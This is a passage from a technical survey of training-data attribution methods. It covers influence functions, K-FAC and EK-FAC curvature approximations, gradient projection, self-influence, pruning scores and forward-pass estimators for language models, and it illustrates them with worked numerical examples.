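The split into A and S is inexact because inputs and output derivatives don't vary independently. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and its input a and output derivative s are both 2 on half the tokens and both 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of a²s², which is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the separate averages of a² and s² and gets 2 × 2 = 4. If instead a is 2 on one half of the tokens and s is 2 on the other half, with each 0 elsewhere, the true curvature is 0 and K-FAC still gives 4.

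### The eigenvalue correction

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, keeps the principal directions of K-FAC's approximation but remeasures the curvature along each one. Each direction pairs one of the 768 eigenvectors of A with one of the 3,072 eigenvectors of S, which gives 2,359,296 directions. K-FAC sets the curvature along each direction to the product of the two eigenvalues, so 3,840 numbers determine all the curvatures. EK-FAC goes through the data once more, rotates each sampled gradient into these directions, and records the average squared component along each. In the single-weight layer, this recovers the true values, 8 and 0.

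EK-FAC stores the extra diagonal's 2,359,296 numbers as well as the two eigenvector matrices, for a total of 5.25 times the number of weights in this layer. Damping only requires adding λ to each curvature before dividing by it. But *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) explains that the correction changes only the scale along each direction, so the error remains where the true principal directions of G differ from K-FAC's.

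For language models, the second measurement also corrects for dependence between tokens. A passage's gradient is the sum of its T token gradients. If these were independent, the passage's curvature would be T times that of one token, and if they were identical, it would be T² times. The factor for real text lies somewhere between and probably differs by direction. Grosse and colleagues expect grammatical roles to be nearly independent from token to token and topics to persist across a passage. They fitted A and S as if tokens were independent, then used the gradients of whole passages to measure the scales.

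Even with this method, they had to simplify the computation to reach 52 billion parameters. They computed influences only through the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and treated the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, as fixed. For the largest models, they also split the approximation within each layer into smaller blocks. In tests against the PBRF, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster.

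Once the curvature took little compute, the training gradients became the bottleneck. Computing them for an entire corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining, and full gradients are so large that loading them from disk takes longer than computing them again. One remedy was to score only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses influential passages that are related in meaning but use other words. The other was *query batching*. Grosse and colleagues compressed each adjusted query gradient to a matrix of rank 32, which for the GPT-2 layer would mean storing 122,880 numbers instead of 2.4 million. Hundreds of queries then fit in memory, and each training gradient can be scored against all of them before it is discarded, though any query added later requires another pass through the corpus.

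### LoGra

Shortening training gradients until they fit on disk makes them reusable. LESS does this with random projection, starting from LoRA gradients, which are already short. For full gradients, the size of the projection matrix becomes a problem. Choe and colleagues calculate that projecting the gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model down to about 4,000 numbers would take a 128-terabyte matrix.

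Their method, LoGra, needs about 1 GB, because it makes use of the same product structure as K-FAC. It projects the inputs and the output derivatives separately and multiplies the short versions:

$$(P_{\mathrm{in}}\otimes P_{\mathrm{out}})(a\otimes s)=(P_{\mathrm{in}}\,a)\otimes(P_{\mathrm{out}}\,s).$$

If each side of the GPT-2 layer shrinks to 64 numbers, the compressed gradient has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. The two projection matrices together have about 246,000 entries, compared with 9.7 billion for a single unstructured matrix. The full gradient never has to be held in memory. The layer's curvature matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, which is small enough for an ordinary computer to invert.

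LoGra's projection discards 99.8% of the numbers in the gradient, which Choe and colleagues justify by analogy with damping. If we measure each component of a gradient relative to its typical size, damping multiplies the contribution of a direction with curvature c by c/(c + λ). This factor is near 1 when c is much larger than λ and near 0 when c is much smaller. Damping therefore already shrinks the contribution of most directions, and projection removes them entirely. The analogy holds only if the projection keeps the directions with high curvature, and a random projection is no more likely to keep those than any others. LoGra therefore has a second version that projects onto the leading eigenvectors of the K-FAC factors.

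Choe and colleagues report up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC with a fifth of the GPU memory, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a dataset of a billion tokens. Much of that gain presumably comes from reading saved gradients, which EK-FAC has to recompute.

### TrackStar

Chang and colleagues combined most of these ideas in TrackStar, the method behind their work on C4. For every training example and every query, it

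1. computes the gradient for all parameters except the token embeddings;
2. divides each entry by √V, the optimiser's estimate of that entry's typical size;
3. projects the result to 65,536 numbers with a two-sided projection like LoGra's;
4. multiplies by R^(−1/2), where R is a curvature matrix in the projected space;
5. scales the vector to length 1.

The score is the dot product of the two resulting vectors. R is an average of products of actual gradients, hence an empirical Fisher of the kind that Grosse and colleagues avoided. Its unusual feature is that it mixes gradients from the training data with gradients from the queries:

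$$R=\alpha R_{\mathrm{query}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\mathrm{train}}.$$

The reason is that many queries share a template such as "is located in the following country", and with R_train alone the top results largely matched the template. Giving the queries a large weight (α was 0.90 or 0.99) makes the template's directions look like high-curvature directions, which the inverse suppresses. But a pair's score then depends on which other queries are in the set, so it can't estimate the effect of removing one example.

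Chang and colleagues tested the parts separately on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. The table shows the share of facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten, and the average tail-patch gain.

| Length 1 | Division by √V | Curvature matrix R | Support in top ten | Tail-patch gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | None | 11.4% | +0.35% |
| Yes | No | None | 35.8% | +0.65% |
| Yes | Yes | None | 41.3% | +0.71% |
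| Yes | No | Training data only | 39.9% | +0.85% |
| Yes | Yes | Training data only | 40.6% | +0.87% |
| Yes | Yes | Mixed | 49.6% | +0.90% |

Normalisation makes the biggest difference in both columns. The ordinary curvature matrix helps much more with the tail-patch gain than with finding supporting sentences. Mixing in the queries does the reverse, so it mainly helps find text about the right subject.

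### LoRIF

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, tested how short the projected gradients can be on GPT-2 small. They used the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between the effects that attribution scores predict for many training subsets and the effects measured by retraining on those subsets. Longer projections gave clearly higher LDS, but they take a lot of storage. Even if we shrink the GPT-2 layer's 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs fourfold, to 192 and 768, we have to store 147,456 numbers per training example for that layer alone, and the layer's curvature matrix takes 87 GB.

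LoRIF compresses both further. It arranges the projected gradient as a matrix with 768 rows and 192 columns and approximates it by one column times one row, which takes 960 numbers to store. Several columns and rows would approximate the matrix more closely, but Li and colleagues found it better to use the disk space for a longer projection.

For the curvature, LoRIF keeps only the r directions v₁, …, v_r along which the training gradients are largest. With c_j for the curvature along v_j, and g now standing for projected gradients, their formula simplifies to

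$$I(z,q)\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[g_q^{\top}g_z-\sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{c_j}{c_j+\lambda}\,(v_j^{\top}g_q)(v_j^{\top}g_z)\Big].$$

A curvature correction can generally be thought of as subtracting from the raw dot product most of what the two gradients share along directions common throughout the training data, which leaves the overlap specific to the pair. The LDS was lower with r = 0, where nothing is subtracted, but came close to the full matrix's result with r far smaller than the projected length.

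Li and colleagues report similar quality to LoGra with 2.3 to 20 times less storage and queries that run 1.3 to 20 times faster. Their largest test used a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

### Does better curvature give better scores?

Hong and colleagues found that better approximations of the inverse curvature matrix consistently gave better influence scores. They tested small networks that classify 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits, varying the length of training and the networks' depth and width. The result was not guaranteed, because the influence formula is already an approximation for neural networks, and a more exact inverse could have computed the wrong quantity more precisely. Most of the loss in quality came from K-FAC's eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects.

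Sindlinger and colleagues, however, found that the eigenvalue correction made little difference for language models. They counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the grammatical phenomenon that the query tested, such as a reflexive pronoun. Averaged over four phenomena, the share was 56.1% with the correction and 55.9% without it. The two rankings had rank correlations of at least 0.97, and they decided that the correction wasn't worth another pass over the data.

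The two findings are compatible. A correction can make scores more accurate without changing which sentences rank highest, and Sindlinger and colleagues counted only the top ten. They also scaled their vectors to unit length and applied a random projection, and either step could mask a modest improvement in curvature. Hong and colleagues used tiny networks and 64-pixel images of digits, so their results may not carry over to language models.

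Other choices had larger effects than the eigenvalue correction. When Sindlinger and colleagues tried query batching, with full training gradients and rank-32 query gradients, its rankings correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from projected gradients. Grosse and colleagues had found the error from rank-32 compression negligible on their 52-billion-parameter model. The low rank or the random projection could have caused the disagreement, but we can't tell which from this comparison, which used 16 query pairs for each phenomenon. Query batching's share of relevant sentences was never higher than the best alternative's, and was at most 6 percentage points lower.

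The evidence for using some curvature is stronger than the evidence for refining it. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest of the three influence methods in Sindlinger and colleagues' main tests, where K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena and TrackStar did best on facts. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, adding curvature after normalisation raised the tail-patch gain further. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times, and obtained an LDS of 0.26 for EK-FAC with full gradients and 0.18 for TrackStar. They attribute TrackStar's lower score to compression, which is plausible, but the two methods also use different curvature matrices.

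### Software and scale

Most of these methods are now available in open-source libraries. Bergson, from the research group EleutherAI, includes K-FAC, EK-FAC and the first public implementation of TrackStar. It can save gradients for later queries, or score the training data while streaming it and keep only the scores. Sindlinger and colleagues used Bergson for their experiments. Quirke and colleagues timed its gradient collection on models of 160 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, using 10 million tokens and up to 16 GPUs.

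dattri-LLM, from the University of Illinois and Google, also covers TracIn and LESS. One source of its speed is an identity that gives the exact dot product of two gradients in a layer without forming either:

$$g_z^{\top}g_q=\sum_{t}\sum_{u}(a_t^{\top}a_u)(s_t^{\top}s_u),$$

where t runs over the tokens of z and u over those of q. The double sum is cheap for short texts and expensive for long ones, so the library estimates the cost of both routes for each layer and takes the cheaper.

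Liu and colleagues used dattri-LLM to run dot products, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four GPUs, and averaged 3.2 times the throughput of the fastest competing library. For K-FAC and EK-FAC, part of the lead over Bergson comes from compression, because dattri-LLM used projected factors and Bergson used full-sized ones. Each run scored 512 training sequences of 512 tokens, about 260,000 tokens in all. The runs show that the computation fits on four GPUs at that model size, but they were far smaller than a search of a pretraining corpus. Chang and colleagues searched 160 billion tokens, with a much smaller model.

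## Pointwise scores: one number per training example

The influence matrix of the one-parameter model fitted to the data 1, 2 and 6 is small enough to write out in full. At the optimum, θ = 3, the three examples have gradients 2, 1 and −3. The Hessian is 1, so each entry of the matrix is the product of two gradients. The last column adds a query that is not in the training data, the number 7, whose gradient is −4.

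| Training example | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 6 | Sum over training data | Query 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | −6 | 0 | −8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −4 |
| 6 | −6 | −3 | 9 | 0 | 12 |

A positive entry means that training on the example lowers the loss on the query. If the goal is to predict 1 well, the most helpful example is the 1 and the most harmful is the 6. For the target 7, the order is reversed, so a ranking that ignores the target will be wrong for at least one of the two targets.

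Averaging each row over the training data doesn't help either, because every row sums to zero. At the optimum the training gradients cancel, so to first order no small change in the examples' weights can lower the average training loss. A useful pointwise score has to come instead from the diagonal of the matrix, the size of the gradients, the model's own probabilities, or an average over a chosen target set.

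### Self-influence

The diagonal holds each example's influence on its own loss,

$$I(z,z)=g_z^{\top}H^{-1}g_z.$$

In the three-number model this self-influence is 4, 1 and 9, so the 6 ranks first. Dividing an example's self-influence by n estimates how much the loss on that example would rise if it were left out of training. For the 6 the estimate is 3, while the true rise is 5.625. The estimates are too low by the same factor for all three numbers, so they still rank them correctly.

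Self-influence measures how training on an example affects the loss on that same example, so it needs no separate target. With a damped Gauss-Newton matrix it is never negative, because training on an example lowers its own loss to first order. It doesn't measure whether the example helps with anything else.

Self-influence is best known for finding wrong labels. If someone has labelled a photograph of a cat as a dog, the other cat pictures push the model towards the right answer and only the mislabelled one pushes it towards the wrong answer, so its self-influence is high. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that clean examples usually have low self-influence because other data support them. The standard test is to corrupt some labels deliberately, rank the training set by self-influence and count how many corrupted examples rank near the top. *f-INE* (2025)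 did this with 20% of the labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One of the methods it tested was TracIn, whose self-influence at a single checkpoint is just the squared length of the gradient. TracIn found almost as many of the wrong labels as the paper's own method and about 4% more than influence functions with a Hessian, so curvature seems to give no advantage for this task.

A high score doesn't prove that an example is wrong. The diagonal entry would be 9 whether the 6 is a typing error or a correct measurement of a rare case.

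Because pretraining text has no labels to corrupt, Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues scrambled the word order of English, Hindi and Bengali web text in *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023). This raised the average self-influence substantially. English text from an unfamiliar domain also scored high. They then used mT5-base, a multilingual language model, to score a large web corpus, removed the passages with the highest self-influence, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. As a check, they trained another model after removing the lowest-scoring passages instead.

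On TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test, the model trained on random data scored 49.1, the model trained without high-scoring examples scored 51.6, and the model trained without low-scoring examples scored 47.9. The order was the same on all five tests and under both ways of fine-tuning. But all ten comparisons use the same three pretrained models, so the differences may be no larger than the normal variation between pretraining runs. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, filtering added 1.2 points, while a second baseline of the same size in the paper scored 4.2 points above the first. Different training settings could explain that gap, but if they don't, the 1.2-point gain is weak evidence that filtering helps.

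### Memorisation and near-duplicates

Self-influence is also a common measure of memorisation. If a model predicts a passage well only when that passage was in its training data, the model has presumably memorised it. This reasoning fails when the data contain near-copies. Adding a second 6 to the three numbers moves the best θ closer to 6, to 3.75, yet the self-influence of each 6 falls from 9 to about 5.1.

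Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the same effect in a language model by retraining it instead of using a formula. They took 1,000 question-and-answer records and added another 100 in five versions each, one with the original answer and four with one token of the answer replaced at random. They then trained 1,000 copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, each on a random half of these 1,500 records. The influence of record A on record B is the average loss on B in models trained without A, minus the average loss on B in models trained with A. These values form a 1,500 by 1,500 matrix, with self-influence on the diagonal.

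| Type of record | Self-influence | Overlap of generated and true answer (BLEU) | Largest influence divided by second largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.410 | 0.070 | 9.1 |
| With near-duplicates | 0.495 | 0.363 | 1.3 |

Given only the question, the models reproduced the answer far more closely when the record had near-duplicates, although these records had about a third of the self-influence of the others. A model trained without one version had still seen two of the other four on average, so leaving that version out made less difference. Using self-influence to find private text that a model might leak would therefore rank these records as safer. The last column of the table shows the risk that self-influence misses, but its values take a row or column of pairwise scores to compute.

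Meeus and colleagues made these duplicates artificially, but they also found natural ones in a second experiment with 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. One image had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a near-copy had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

### The size of the gradient or the error

Instead of combining a gradient with a query, one can simply measure how long it is. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, define the *GraNd* score of an example as the average length of its loss gradient at an early point in training, taken over several runs with different starting parameters:

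$$\mathrm{GraNd}_t(z)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla L(z;\theta_t)\rVert .$$

The justification is a bound. If training leaves z out of one gradient step with learning rate η, the effect of that step on the loss for any query q changes by at most

$$\eta\,\lVert g_q\rVert\,\lVert g_z\rVert .$$

An example with a short gradient therefore has little effect on any query at that step. An example with a long gradient doesn't necessarily have a large effect, as Paul and colleagues point out, because long gradients can cancel one another. Gradient length also doesn't show whether an example helps or harms a query. In the three-number model, the gradient lengths are 2, 1 and 3, and the example 6 scores 3 whether the target is 1, which it harms, or 7, which it helps.

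*EL2N* is a simpler substitute that needs no gradient. It is the length of the error vector (the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label), again averaged over runs. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the label is the first class, the error vector is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and its length is 0.37. If the label is the third, the vector is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) and its length is 1.16. EL2N approximates GraNd when the gradients of the model's different outputs are roughly perpendicular and similar in size.

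Neither score uses a target. Paul and colleagues computed EL2N a few passes through the data into training, averaged it over ten runs, and found that they could drop the lower-scoring half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. They originally reported that GraNd worked before any training. Kirsch found in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) that this result didn't reproduce and traced it to a software bug, and Paul and colleagues corrected their paper.

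Paul and colleagues kept the examples with long gradients, whereas Thakkar and colleagues discarded them, even though TracIn's self-influence is the square of the same gradient length. The stage of training probably explains most of this difference. Early in training, a long gradient often marks something the model has yet to learn, while in a well-trained model it more often marks an error or oddity that the model cannot fit. Thakkar and colleagues used this in a second method, which gives passages with high self-influence more weight early in pretraining and less weight later. Label noise also affects the choice, since Paul and colleagues gained more from leaving out the highest-scoring examples when more labels were wrong. So even with correct scores, one still has to decide which end of the ranking to keep.

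In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) averaged EL2N over the tokens of each passage of pretraining text and trained models with 124 million parameters on the bottom, middle or top of the ranking. The middle did best, though it never beat training on all the text. Ranking by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, did better than ranking by EL2N. The comparison gave perplexity an advantage, however, because the best perplexity ranking used a fully trained model with 52 billion parameters, while the EL2N scores came from partly trained models with 124 million.

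### SelectIT and the model's own probabilities

*SelectIT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) prompts a language model to rate the quality of each fine-tuning example from 1 to K, with K = 5 in the paper's experiments. The method doesn't generate any text. It takes the model's next-token probabilities for "1" to "5" and rescales them to sum to 1.

At the *token level*, the base rating is the number with the highest probability, p. SelectIT multiplies it by the average gap between p and the probabilities of the other ratings, which simplifies to

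$$S^{\text{token}}=S^{\text{base}}\times\frac{Kp-1}{K-1}.$$

If the probabilities are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.20, the base rating is 4, the multiplier is 0.5 and the score is 2.0. The multiplier is 1 when all the probability is on one rating and 0 when it is spread evenly.

At the *sentence level*, the model rates each example under K wordings of the rating prompt, and SelectIT divides the mean of the scores by 1 plus α times their standard deviation. With α = 0.2 and scores of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.1, the mean is 2.1, the standard deviation is 0.2 and the result is 2.02. Only the rating prompt varies in the original method, although Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür describe this step as combining the uncertainties of all the tokens in a sentence.

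At the *model level*, several models rate the example and SelectIT averages their sentence-level scores, weighted by parameter count. Liu and colleagues used Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so the largest had 78% of the weight. They then kept the top 20% of a set of 52,000 instructions.

Multiplying a rating by a measure of confidence can rank a higher-rated example below a lower-rated one. If the model splits its probability 51% to 49% between ratings of 5 and 4, the token-level score is only 1.94. An example with all its probability on 2 scores 2.0.

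SelectIT has no target set, so it rates examples only on the criterion in its rating prompt, which is general quality. In practice it tends to select long examples and calculations. When Liu and colleagues selected examples by length alone, their 13-billion-parameter model did as well on average as it did with SelectIT.

A newer score uses the probabilities of the example's own tokens instead of a rating. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose worked solutions, written by strong "teacher" models, for training a weaker "student". Each token has a rank among all the tokens the student might have predicted, where 1 is the most likely, and a surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. The *Rank-Surprisal Ratio* is the sum of the ranks divided by the sum of the surprisals, and lower is better. A token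 with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6, so its ratio is 0.65 if it ranks third and 13 if it ranks sixtieth. The score favours text that the student wouldn't have written itself but whose tokens are still among its more likely alternatives.

The ratio's rank correlation with the student's performance after training averaged 0.86 across 11 teachers and five students. That correlation is over whole sets of 5,000 solutions, one set per teacher, so it is weaker evidence about single examples. The training data and the tests were also all mathematics, and a score without a target loses little when every candidate already suits the task.

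### Averaging over a target set

The remaining pointwise score does depend on the target: it is the row average over a target set. If the target set consists of the numbers 1 and 7, the averages for the three training examples are −2, −1 and 3. The 6 then ranks first, although it makes the prediction for 1 worse. The single target 4 would give the same three scores, so you can't tell from the averages that the 6 improves one prediction and worsens the other.

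With cosine similarities, the rows no longer sum to zero when the targets are the training examples themselves. Every entry of the three-number matrix becomes +1 or −1, and the rows sum to +1, +1 and −1. These sums show only that two of the numbers are below the mean and one is above it.

*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) fine-tunes models to tutor people in African languages. It scores each training example by taking the dot product of its gradient with each validation gradient and averaging over the validation set. Most scores were positive, so most examples helped overall, though not necessarily with every language or skill in the set.

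The target can also be the model's mistakes. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) averages influence over the test images that a model misclassified to find training images with flipped labels. On handwritten digits, most of the flipped examples had raised the loss on those test images, while most of the others had lowered it. The two groups overlapped more on chest X-rays. Unlike self-influence, this approach requires reliable test labels.

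### Where pointwise scores are enough

A score without a target is most useful when the target hardly matters. For example, a wrong label is worth correcting whatever the model is for, and the scores can show a person checking labels by hand where to look first. Rare but correct examples will also appear near the top of the list, but reviewing them takes only a little time. Automatic deletion is riskier because it can remove correct examples. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025), which ranks examples by their influence on a validation set, flips 20% of the labels in two-class language tasks and removes the lowest-ranked 30% of the data. Even a perfect ranking would then delete one correct example for every two wrong ones.

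Developers of general-purpose models often can't list the tasks they are training for, but they can still remove scrambled text, which is bad for nearly every task. Target-free scores are probably most reliable for finding such text and much less reliable for ranking the acceptable text that remains, because the best example for one user may be the worst for another.

Pointwise scores also take much less storage than pairwise scores. For the 365 million passages of C4, one four-byte number per passage takes 1.5 GB, while a matrix with 5,000 targets would take 7.3 TB. A row average is just as compact, but it changes with every new target. A developer can compute a target-free score once and reuse it, for instance to shrink the pool before computing pairwise scores for the remaining passages.

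## Estimating influence with forward passes or a small trained network

Some methods estimate influence from losses, which require only forward passes, instead of computing a gradient for every training example. Others compute scores for a few pairs and train a small network to predict the rest.

### DELIFT: testing an example in the prompt

DELIFT scores a training example by placing it in the model's prompt. Suppose the training example z has the question x_z and the answer y_z, and the target q has the question x_q and the answer y_q. The model f first predicts the answer to x_q alone, and then again with z in front of it. The score is the improvement,

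$$s(z,q)=D\big(y_q,\,f(x_q)\big)-D\big(y_q,\,f(x_z,y_z,x_q)\big),$$

where D is a distance between 0 and 1 that shows how far the prediction is from the correct answer. If the distance falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the score is +0.15. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür print the two terms in the opposite order, which would give helpful examples negative scores.

DELIFT puts the training example z and the target in the same prompt, so it has to run the model separately for each pair. It can reuse only the prediction for the target without z.

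To choose data from these scores, DELIFT uses a *facility location* function. For a selection S, it adds up the best score that any selected example achieves on each target:

$$F(S)=\sum_q \max_{z\in S}\, s(z,q).$$

In the first section's small matrix of invented numbers, selecting A and C gives 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Adding a copy of A leaves the total at 1.4, so the rule does not favor the copy. This avoids the near-copies that accumulate when a method picks the examples with the highest individual scores.

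But an example that helps in a prompt may not help in training. An example with a one-word answer can improve the model's answer to another question just by showing the expected format. If thousands of other training examples have the same format, leaving this one out of training would change almost nothing. The inverse Hessian in the influence formula accounts for the rest of the training data, and DELIFT's pairwise score has no equivalent term.

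### Mirrored influence

Another approach is to train on the query and see which training examples the model then predicts differently. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, propose that the effect of a training example on a query correlates with the effect of the query on that training example. For the influence formula this is exactly true. The Hessian is a symmetric matrix, so swapping the two gradients leaves the result unchanged:

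$$g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_z=g_z^{\top}H^{-1}g_q.$$

The two effects can differ for real changes to the training data. For the one-parameter model fitted to 1, 2 and 6, with 7 as the query, the table compares removing each training example with adding the 7 to the data.

| Training example | Rise in loss on 7 if we remove the example | Fall in loss on the example if we add 7 | Influence formula, I/n |
|---|---|---|---|
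| 1 | −3.50 | −2.50 | −2.67 |
| 2 | −1.88 | −1.50 | −1.33 |
| 6 | +7.13 | +2.50 | +4.00 |

The sizes differ, but the signs and the order are the same in every column. That is enough if the goal is only to rank the training examples.

Ko and colleagues tested the hypothesis by retraining small image classifiers. For logistic regression, where training has a single solution and almost no randomness, they paired single training images with single test images. On three datasets, the two effects had Pearson correlations of at least 0.967 and rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.90.

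For a small convolutional network, the effect of a single image was indistinguishable from the noise between training runs. The experiment therefore compared 30 groups of training images with a whole test set, after half the training data had been given wrong labels. The share of wrong labels ranged from 0% in one group to 100% in another. Pearson correlations were between 0.86 and 0.98.

That design makes a high correlation easy to get. Wrong labels harm predictions on a clean test set, and adding a clean test set to the training data makes the wrong labels harder to fit. Both effects therefore grow with the share of wrong labels in each group, so they could correlate even if the hypothesis were a poor guide to which correctly labelled examples matter most. When only 20% of the labels were wrong, the Pearson correlation on CIFAR-10 dropped to 0.75. None of these tests involved a language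 model.

### Forward-INF

Ko and colleagues turned the hypothesis into a method called Forward-INF. Starting from the trained model, it takes a few *gradient ascent* steps on the query, which raise the query's loss. It runs every training example through the model before and after these steps, and the examples whose loss rises most count as the most influential. Only the query needs backward passes.

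They use ascent because a trained model usually fits the query well already, so further training would barely change the losses. In their experiments, ordinary gradient descent worked about as well.

A short update loses part of the influence formula. If a single ascent step moves the parameters by αg_q, the loss on a training example changes by approximately

$$L(z;\theta+\alpha g_q)-L(z;\theta)\approx \alpha\,g_z^{\top}g_q .$$

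This is the plain dot product of the gradients, with no Hessian. The symmetry argument still holds, but the quantity is now what TracIn computes at its last checkpoint. Forward-INF can differ from TracIn only because it takes several steps, and those steps may be large enough for the approximation to fail.

Forward-INF did much better than influence functions and TracIn in one test. Ko and colleagues used CIFAR-10 training images as queries and checked whether each method ranked the identical training image first. Forward-INF always did, while influence functions did so for at most 45% of queries and TracIn for at most 6%. They suggest that TracIn missed the copies because other images had larger gradients. But the test suits Forward-INF unusually well, since its ascent steps make the model unlearn the same image that the method has to find. Ko and colleagues also chose the number of steps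 and the learning rate using held-out queries of the same kind.

The evidence on language is more limited. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 and searched for training passages that stated the same fact as a query. With 15,000 candidates, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct passage) was 0.210 for Forward-INF and 0.166 for TracIn with one checkpoint. However, each method had limited time and TracIn inspected fewer candidates, so these scores reflect both speed and accuracy. When they paraphrased the text, precision was 15.5% for both methods.

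### DABGO: steps in both directions

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, extended this approach to sentences that a model writes itself. Their method, DABGO, makes two altered copies of the trained model. One takes ten ascent steps on the sentence and the other takes ten descent steps. The score of a training passage is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies:

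$$s(z,q)=\big|L(z;\theta_-)-L(z;\theta_+)\big|.$$

DABGO also restores some of the curvature by dividing each entry of the query's gradient by the corresponding diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, an average of squared gradients over the training data. For small steps, the change in a passage's loss is then proportional to g_zᵀF⁻¹g_q, which has the form of the influence formula with the diagonal matrix F in place of the Hessian. Using both directions also helps numerically, because the second-order terms in the loss cancel in the difference if the two updates are exact opposites.

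The absolute value discards the sign. In the one-parameter model, the influence matrix entries for the query 7 are −8, −4 and 12 for the training examples 1, 2 and 6. Ranking by absolute value moves the training example 1 from last place to second, although it is the most harmful of the three. DABGO's ranking can therefore show which passages are closely tied to a sentence, but not which of them made the sentence more likely.

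Berdoz and colleagues trained two GPT-2-type models, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on books from Project Gutenberg. They tested attribution with a version of Chang and colleagues' tail-patch. They took one training step on the top-ranked passages and measured how much the likelihood of the generated sentence changed in either direction. This table gives the average change for the top ten passages. Gecko is a text-embedding model, and BM25 is a search formula based on shared words.

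| Method | Wikipedia | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 8.8% | 50.0% |
| TrackStar | 8.9% | 56.2% |
| Gecko | 29.9% | 215.8% |
| BM25 | 57.0% | 103.0% |
| DABGO | 77.7% | 355.1% |

DABGO did best here, though BM25 beat it on Wikipedia when only the top passage counted. But the test closely resembles DABGO's own score. DABGO trains on the sentence and measures the unsigned change on the passage, and the tail-patch does the reverse. A good result therefore supports the symmetry for small updates more than any claim about how the model came to write the sentence. TrackStar also ran without the mixture of query and training gradients that had helped it find supporting text.

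Berdoz and colleagues checked the scores by retraining, for four sentences from the Gutenberg model. Removing DABGO's top 20, 50 or 100 passages raised the loss on those sentences more than removing those chosen by any other method. Retraining gives better evidence than the tail-patch because it measures the effect of leaving text out. The rise in loss suggests that many of the removed passages had been helpful, but four sentences are too few to show how often this would happen.

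### ZOIF: influence without any backward pass

Forward-INF and DABGO still need backward passes for the query. *ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removes these too, mainly to save memory. A backward pass needs the intermediate results from every layer, whereas a forward pass can discard them as it goes.

One can estimate a gradient from losses by moving the parameters a little in a random direction u and seeing how fast the loss changes. Multiplying that slope by u and averaging over K random directions gives

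$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{L(\theta+2\alpha u_k)-L(\theta)}{2\alpha}\,u_k .$$

Suppose the true gradient is (2, −1). The slope is 1 along the direction (1, 1) and 3 along (1, −1). The average of 1 × (1, 1) and 3 × (1, −1) is (2, −1), the true gradient. Two well-chosen directions are enough for two parameters, but a language model has millions of parameters, so recovering its gradient exactly would take millions of directions.

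ZOIF uses this estimate in three steps:

1. It estimates the average gradient ḡ over the target set.
2. It looks for a movement Δ of the parameters that approximates H⁻¹ḡ.
3. It moves the parameters slightly along Δ and measures how the loss on each training example changes.

For the second step, He and colleagues avoid inverting the Hessian by minimising

$$L_{\text{pool}}(\theta)-L_{\text{pool}}(\theta_0)-\tilde g_0^{\top}(\theta-\theta_0)-\bar g^{\top}(\theta-\theta_0),$$

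where L_pool is the average loss over the candidate data, θ₀ stands for the starting parameters and g̃₀ is the estimated gradient of L_pool there. Subtracting the slope leaves only the curvature of the loss, approximately ½ΔᵀHΔ. The minimum of ½ΔᵀHΔ − ḡᵀΔ is at Δ = H⁻¹ḡ.

In the one-parameter model with the target 7, ḡ is −4 and the curvature is 1, so Δ = −4. With α = 0.001, the third step moves θ from 3 to 2.996. The loss on the training example 6 rises by 0.012008, and dividing by 0.001 gives 12.008, close to the exact influence of 12. The third step is the same as mirrored influence, except that it corrects for curvature and moves θ only very slightly.

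ZOIF gives each training example one score for the whole target set, an estimate of its row sum in the influence matrix.

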